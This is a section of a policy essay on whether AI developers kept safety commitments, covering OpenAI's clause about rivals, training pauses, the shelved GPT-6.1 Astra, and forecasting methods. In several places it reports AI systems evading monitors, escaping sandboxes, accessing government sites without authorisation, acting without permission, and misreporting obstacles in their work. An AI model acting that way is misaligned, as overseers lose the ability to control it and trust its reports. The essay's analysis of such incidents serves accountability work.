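| July 2026 (alleged) | OpenAI would halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified safeguards | Critics said an internal model had already reached that level | OpenAI reported possible Critical capability in a different model on 7 August | Competition; a public security breach |

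OpenAI's 20% pledge covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so the pledge would have become easier to keep as OpenAI's supply grew. If that supply tripled every year, the whole amount pledged would have equalled less than 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI never published how it would count the computing power it used towards the pledge, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because former employees talked to journalists.

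Google's and xAI's delays were less serious. Both companies eventually published what they had promised, although people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro before Google published its safety report. xAI missed two deadlines, counting the Seoul deadline, for which it published only a draft that covered future models and not the ones it was then selling.

Some other cases are too uncertain to count. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, depends on how one reads an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

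Developers were competing in every case in the table, but also whenever they kept a promise, so the table cannot show that competition caused the reversals. Showing that would require comparing periods of stronger and weaker competition, which no one has done for AI companies.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make an existing route to severe harm much easier. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" model could open a new route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards even while OpenAI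 is developing it.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* added that the company might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

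The clause is based on marginal risk, the harm OpenAI's model would add to a world that already contains the rival's. Suppose a terrorist group has a 10% chance of getting the help it needs from a rival's poorly protected model. With OpenAI's current safeguards, the group has a 1% chance of getting that help from OpenAI's model, and OpenAI is considering weaker safeguards that would raise this to 8%. If the group would succeed with OpenAI's model only in cases where it would have succeeded with the rival's anyway, its overall chance stays at 10%, and the weaker safeguards do no additional harm.

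But the group might try both models, and one might help where the other refuses. If the two attempts are independent, the group's overall chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.01) = 10.9%

with the stronger safeguards and

1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.08) = 17.2%

with the weaker ones. OpenAI would still be more careful than its rival, but the overall risk would have risen by more than half. The requirement not to increase overall risk is therefore much more important than the requirement to stay ahead of the rival. It is also the harder one for outsiders to check, because it depends on OpenAI's own estimate.

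Under the framework, an internal group of safety leaders advises OpenAI's executives, who can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the executives' decisions. Unless the board stepped in, the executives who most want to match a rival's release would therefore also decide whether OpenAI had met the conditions for doing so. The Future of Life Institute recommended ending the executives' power to overrule the safety group.

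Fortune (2025) quoted several critics of the clause, including Max Tegmark, the institute's president. The Decoder noted that the clause appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Anthropic had added a similar footnote to its policy six months earlier, which drew much less criticism. OpenAI's version is stricter in one respect, because it requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain better than the rival's.

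The clause appears to still be in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's thresholds on 1 September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, used the same three categories, and OpenAI had not announced a replacement by then. OpenAI would also have to announce any use of the clause, and it has not done so.

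In May 2026, OpenAI also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. It explains that practices going beyond current legal requirements belong in the Preparedness Framework. As at Anthropic, this split probably makes the more demanding promises easier to change, because officials will look mainly at the legal document.

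### Promises kept at a cost

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this. It tightened security around the model's weights and added filters that block dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests a few months earlier, similar filters added about 24% to the cost of running a model and caused the model to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests.

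Anthropic could have avoided these burdens by declaring that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong, so the decision is fairly good evidence that the policy influenced the company. However, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, so it kept a slightly easier promise than the one it had originally made. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it applied its safeguards for High biological capability to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the product had reached that level.

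OpenAI gave up more when it slowed development in August 2026. Its framework states that OpenAI will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was developing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

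OpenAI also began monitoring much more of what its models did during training and testing, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates the increase. If the monitored models used 30% of a cluster, monitoring them would take another 6%.

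Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. Some training and testing of Astra continued under tighter security, while many other tasks remained paused. The literal wording of the promise requires OpenAI to halt only until it has specified adequate safeguards, but another part of the framework requires those safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI stopped too late if Nathan Calvin of Encode was right when he told Fortune (2026) in July that a model the company was already using internally appeared to have met the Critical criteria.

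By August, OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful, because one of its systems had just broken into another company and a second breach could have brought lawsuits and new laws. According to Axios, OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the first breach. Since the breach and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other, we cannot tell how long OpenAI would have paused because of the framework alone.

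### Why a list of reversals misleads

Journalists rarely write about a company that did what it said it would. Suppose developers break a share b of their promises, and that the public hears about a share r of the broken ones and a share k of the kept ones. The share of broken promises among those the public hears about is then

br / (br + (1 − b)k).

If developers break 10% of their promises, and the news reports 90% of the broken promises but only 10% of the kept ones, half of the promises in the news will be broken. A reader who relied on the news would think developers break 50% of their promises, five times the true rate.

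Some promises are also too vague to break. The White House commitments included one to "empower" trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had to invent a test for whether a company had done so. A company that promised a specific number of staff could clearly fail, so companies that make precise promises are more likely to end up on a list of reversals. Many other promises have not yet come due. If a developer promised in 2023 to pause if its models reached some threshold, and none has reached it, the developer has neither kept nor broken that promise.

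Some changes also improve a policy. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the April 2025 version, which introduced the clause about rivals, "clearly better" than the old one, though still inadequate. The new version paid much more attention to the danger that a model might pursue the wrong goals while OpenAI was using it internally. Google added the same danger to its framework, along with the risk of models manipulating people, even as it retreated from its promise to pause. Counting each rewrite as a reversal would miss these improvements.

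News reports probably still exaggerate how often developers break promises that outsiders can check, but they may understate it for promises about internal work. Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a developer, so some promises have probably failed without anyone noticing. This applies especially to promises about security and computing power for safety research, where the White House study found little evidence.

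### Which promises lasted

We can at least compare different kinds of promises, though there are few cases of each.

| Kind of promise | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or safety report | Low | Yes | The leading American developers published frameworks, some late; Mistral and Z.ai had not by June 2026 |
| Add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold | Moderate | Partly | Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2025; critics dispute some later cases |
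| Reserve computing power for safety research | High | Hardly | OpenAI fell far short, according to former staff |
| Stop training or delay a release | Possibly very high | Partly | Four developers weakened their promises; OpenAI paused some training in 2026 |
| Protect model weights from theft | High | Hardly | Mostly unknown |

Promises to pause fared worst. All four developers that the Future of Life Institute named had weakened theirs, generally before the promise had forced a long pause. Promises that were easier to keep lasted longer, as we would expect if developers weigh the burden of keeping a promise against the consequences of breaking it. New laws may also help explain the difference. California and the EU now require frameworks from large developers, but neither requires a developer to pause because an earlier version of its policy said it would.

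Specific promises did not always hold, including OpenAI's 20% compute pledge and Anthropic's original conditions for a pause, which were among the most specific any developer had made. Specific wording did make failures easier to spot, which sometimes helped. xAI had named a date for publishing its framework, so the Midas Project could point out the missed deadline the day after, and xAI published the framework three months later. Critics could point to much less when OpenAI's alignment team was short of chips.

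How easy a promise was to check may therefore have affected how companies broke it more than whether they broke it. Developers tended to rewrite promises in public documents, where they had to give some explanation, while OpenAI appears to have simply missed its pledge of computing power. This is a guess, because there is only one clear case of a company simply missing a pledge.

The first section's prediction that reversals would be concentrated among specific, easily undone promises was broadly right, but it left out the cost of keeping them. A promise to publish a safety report is specific and no harder to withdraw than a promise to pause, yet it has lasted much better. OpenAI's new framework will be a good test of whether cost explains the difference. If cost matters most, OpenAI will keep its promises to publish test results and narrow its promise to halt development of Critical models,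 which first proved expensive to keep in 2026. If OpenAI keeps or strengthens the promise to halt development and drops the clause about rivals, cost will have mattered less than the record so far suggests.

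## Where prediction from incentives fails

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Two simple theories did not predict this: a profit theory, in which a developer sells a better model as soon as it has one, and a race theory, in which nobody delays while rivals are close.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* pointed out that OpenAI sold Astra despite admitting at launch that the model sometimes tried to evade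 monitoring.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a sandbox (a test environment meant to be sealed off from outside systems) found a gap in the network filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that a monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff responded three minutes later. OpenAI considered this less serious than its earlier breaches, but it abandoned the training run and on 25 September announced a pause in training its newest models. ChatGPT kept running during the pause, which was the second in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

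Three days later, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI turned to making later models safer.

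OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

Its alignment results were mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons with GPT-6 Astra do not show how much it improved on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But leaving out obstacles is a milder form of one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve that model, so OpenAI cannot simply have required each new model to be at least as honest as the last.

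### What the delay cost

Customers who would have got GPT-6.1 Astra in October waited 17 to 47 days longer for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI does not publish quarterly results, but if a month's delay cost it $0.7 billion, as estimated earlier for Anthropic, the wait would have cost it roughly $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion.

The real figure was probably lower, because OpenAI had other new models to sell. Its *Deployment safety* page lists October updates to two GPT-6 models and a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI would have lost little by failing to attract more customers while it was turning some away. However, if GPT-6.1 Astra was much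 cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra, as GPT-6.2 Astra was, releasing it would have eased the shortage.

The faults were also commercial problems, since few businesses want an agent that lies about whether it has finished a job or uses a service they never approved. People who expect developers to maximise profit have always accepted that reliable models sell better, so they can fairly say that OpenAI was refusing to sell a defective product. They would find it harder to explain a month's delay to check for biological weapons risks.

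The delay could also fit a more careful race theory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a lead can take precautions and still stay ahead, and OpenAI had just said it had overtaken Anthropic.

### Whether OpenAI feared lawsuits or scandal

Once researchers had documented that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people, anyone it harmed could have used their results in court. But a company worried only about liability could have warned customers and released the model anyway, much as OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's attempts to evade monitoring and still released it. So fear of lawsuits explains careful disclosure better than it explains not releasing the model.

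Fear of scandal is a better explanation. Altman had publicly backed a slowdown on 12 September. AI executives were to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), and Altman was to address OpenAI's developer conference the same day. OpenAI had also recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. A new model that ignored its instructions would have been very embarrassing then. The researchers who had objected to it could also have resigned and said why, so OpenAI could not count on keeping the test results secret.

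Anthropic's conduct that summer fits the same pattern. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got out of test environments. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. Both companies gave up some commercial progress soon after accidents they had to explain in public.

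Fear of scandal does not easily explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face breach, when it already had good reason to avoid another embarrassment. Alarm grew during September, but so did the evidence of a fault, since GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor. We cannot tell from one decision which mattered more. If fear of scandal was the main reason, OpenAI will release a model with similar faults when the public is paying less attention, but if its safety standard was the main reason, it will hold such a model back even then. Outsiders may never hear about a model held back in a quiet month, because journalists would have less reason to look for it.

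### Leaders' convictions and corporate form

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, mainly citing competition, and refused a demand from the Pentagon, a powerful customer, for unrestricted use of Claude. It is hard to explain both decisions with one simple theory.

Goldblatt treats the refusal as a test of corporate governance. OpenAI, which had the most elaborate controls in the industry, did not visibly resist the government, while Anthropic had less elaborate controls but a leader willing to accept a grave commercial risk. Goldblatt concludes, in the abstract on LexBlog, that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" distinguished the two companies. On this view, no structure can make executives resist a government far more powerful than they are, though a good one can make a failure visible and damaging enough for outsiders to respond.

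The comparison shows that elaborate controls are not enough. It is much weaker evidence that conviction matters, because the two companies differed in other ways. Anthropic already had military contracts containing its limits, so it was being asked to give something up, while OpenAI was being offered new work on classified networks. OpenAI had also just seen the government punish Anthropic.

If Amodei's convictions explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon, they also have to explain why it dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little good, but that argument applies almost as well to refusing the Pentagon, which had other willing suppliers. Amodei might answer that Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier, and so its influence, during a long pause, whereas it could survive losing the Pentagon. He might also think it wrong to take part in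 mass surveillance even if somebody else will do it. Both answers are reasonable, but an outsider who knew only that Amodei had strong convictions could not have predicted which commitment he would keep.

Anthropic's corporate structure may have mattered because it protected Amodei, the chief executive. In February 2026, investors elected only one of the company's directors, so they could not have replaced him for risking their money. A chief executive with the same beliefs and an ordinary board might have given in, or lost his job. To separate the leader's influence from the structure's, we would need to see a company change its leader but keep its structure, or the reverse. That may eventually happen at Anthropic, if the founders leave and the Long-Term Benefit Trust remains.

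### Whether refusing was profitable

A defender of the profit theory can reply that Anthropic's refusal was good business because it impressed customers and helped the company recruit and keep researchers, many of whom care about how governments use their work.

On the earlier illustrative figures, Anthropic stood to lose $100 million a year from the contract and an expected $750 million from the government's retaliation, or $850 million in all. If keeping a leading researcher is worth $10 million, the refusal had to stop 85 from leaving to make up for that loss. That is plausible, since hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter against the same uses that week. But adding the expected loss of $3.8 billion from Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic raises the number to 465, which makes the reply far less plausible. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which number is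 closer to the truth.

The profit-based explanation of Anthropic's refusal also came after the event. Before 26 February, an analyst using the profit theory would have pointed to the contract and the threats and predicted that Anthropic would give in. If it had, the same analyst could have said that no company risks billions of dollars over two clauses. Because the theory can explain both outcomes equally well, it gave no reason to expect either.

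### An example with probabilities

We can measure how much an event supports or weakens a theory by how probable the theory made the event beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under the profit theory Anthropic had a 0.9 chance of dropping its pause and a 0.1 chance of refusing the Pentagon. Under a mission theory, in which the founders will give up a lot of profit for safety, the chances were 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose also that we began by thinking the two theories equally likely, and that the two decisions were independent under each theory.

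The probability of both events together was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the profit theory and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 under the mission theory. The odds of the profit theory to the mission theory are now 0.09 to 0.30, or 0.3 to 1, so the profit theory's probability is 0.3/1.3, or 23%.

Now suppose the profit theory's defender adds reputation, and says that a company that cares about its reputation had a 0.5 chance of refusing.

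| Version of the profit theory | Drops the pause | Refuses the Pentagon | Odds against the mission theory | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |
| Reputation affects only the refusal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Reputation affects both decisions | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The second version raises the profit theory's probability from 23% to 60% without any new evidence about Anthropic. It also sets the first probability too high, because a company that cares about its reputation should be slower to break its best-known promise. The third version lowers that probability to 0.6, which makes the two theories equally probable.

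Even the third version is too generous if the defender thought of reputation only after the refusal. A fairer method splits the profit theory's original 50% equally between a version without reputation and a version with it. After the evidence, the version without reputation has 9%, the version with it has 30%, and the mission theory has 61%.

The added incentive, reputation, should also apply to other companies. xAI, OpenAI and Google all accepted the government's terms. If reputation gave each a 0.5 chance of refusing, the chance that all three would accept was 0.125. Without reputation, each had a 0.9 chance of accepting, and the chance that all three would was 0.73. Adding reputation therefore makes the profit theory five times better at predicting Anthropic's decision but almost six times worse at predicting the other three.

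A defender of incentive-based prediction can reply that reputation matters more to Anthropic than to the other companies. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence, such as how many of each company's recruits turned down better offers because of its safety record.

### Other reasons the method fails

Even when an analyst has listed every incentive correctly, the incentives may conflict, and their relative strength may be unknown. Suppose a scandal over GPT-6.1 Astra would have cost OpenAI $50 billion, and the delay from shelving the model cost between $0.4 billion and $1.1 billion. Shelving it saved money on average if release would have raised the chance of a scandal by more than a threshold that lies between 0.8 and 2.2 percentage points. An outsider who thinks the increase was anywhere from 0.5 to 5 points cannot predict the decision.

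What counts as self-interest also depends on what executives believe. By the earlier estimate, a month of testing is worth it to Anthropic's shareholders if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about one in 2,100. Two chief executives might have the same shares and rivals, both be trying to make money, and agree that the month would remove a hundredth of the danger. If one puts the chance of disaster at 10%, the month lowers it by one in 1,000 and is worth taking, but if the other puts it at 1%, the month lowers it by only one in 10,000 and isn't. And if we infer these beliefs from the executives' conduct, we can't then use them to predict the same conduct.

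The same incentives can support more than one outcome. In the race models, it is stable for all companies to take care and also stable for all of them to race, and which happens depends on trust. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although Siddiqui noted that the companies might find it hard to agree. To predict whether they would pause, an analyst would have needed to know what each chief executive expected the others to do, which even the chief executives may not have known.

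There are also too few companies to test a theory properly. Suppose a theory correctly predicts 80% of yes-or-no decisions. On average, we would need about 16 independent decisions to get 20 to 1 evidence that it is better than tossing a coin. Five well-known American developers might produce that many in a year or two, but their decisions are not independent. They watch one another, hire one another's staff and face the same governments, so one scare can delay several models at once.

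Finally, predictions can fail because people act on them. Critics warned the two attorneys general that OpenAI's nonprofit would lose control, and the officials helped prevent that. Anyone scoring forecasts would count the warning as an error, although it may have been among the most useful. Companies also respond to predictions. If everyone expects Anthropic never to pause, Anthropic gains more by pausing once, and it can choose a time when a pause would hurt it little.

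Developers also try to change the incentives on which analysts base their predictions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for government interventions that "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If governments adopted such a rule, rivals would bear the same burden, and delays before the rule would be a poor guide to delays after it.

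### How dated forecasts have done

The best protection against explaining everything afterwards is to publish a forecast with a probability and a deadline. Few people have done this for AI companies' commitments. Jesse Fried came fairly close in June 2026, when he told *Fortune* that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreements (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

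| Forecast | Made | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete: three predictions about the financial terms of OpenAI's restructuring | May 2025 | Two right, one too low |
| Fried: OpenAI may ask to reopen its state agreements if its structure hampers a listing | June 2026 | Unresolved, because OpenAI has not tried to complete a listing |
| Fried: Anthropic's mission guardians will back off if investors strongly object | June 2026 | No public test, and the investor override has changed |
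| Mowshowitz: Anthropic will not make a long and costly pause | 2026 | Right so far, with no deadline |

Fried's forecast about OpenAI is hard to score because he made it in conversation. "Wouldn't surprise me" might mean a 20% chance or a 60% one, and he gave no date. There is also no sign that his condition has been met, since neither explanation for OpenAI's postponed listing involves the company's structure. His forecast about Anthropic has a different problem, because it relied on an investor override that investors no longer appear to control.

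Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the invented example, the profit theory without reputation scores 0.01 for the dropped pause and 0.81 for the refusal, an average of 0.41. The mission theory averages about 0.21.

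The ranking depends heavily on which events we score. If the profit theory had also given xAI, OpenAI and Google a 0.9 chance of accepting the government's terms, its average over all five forecasts would be 0.17, well ahead of a coin toss. It would have been right about four decisions and badly wrong about the one that people most wanted to predict. Any theory that relies on incentives will look useless if we score only surprising events and excellent if we score mostly routine ones.

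To avoid this, forecasters should agree on the questions before they know the answers. Forecasting platforms, where many people give probabilities and the site scores them later, suit this well. A good question might be whether OpenAI will announce by the end of 2027 that it has used its clause about rivals, because anyone could check the answer. A worse question is whether OpenAI will ask to reopen its state agreements, because it could approach the attorneys general in private and drop the idea if they refused.
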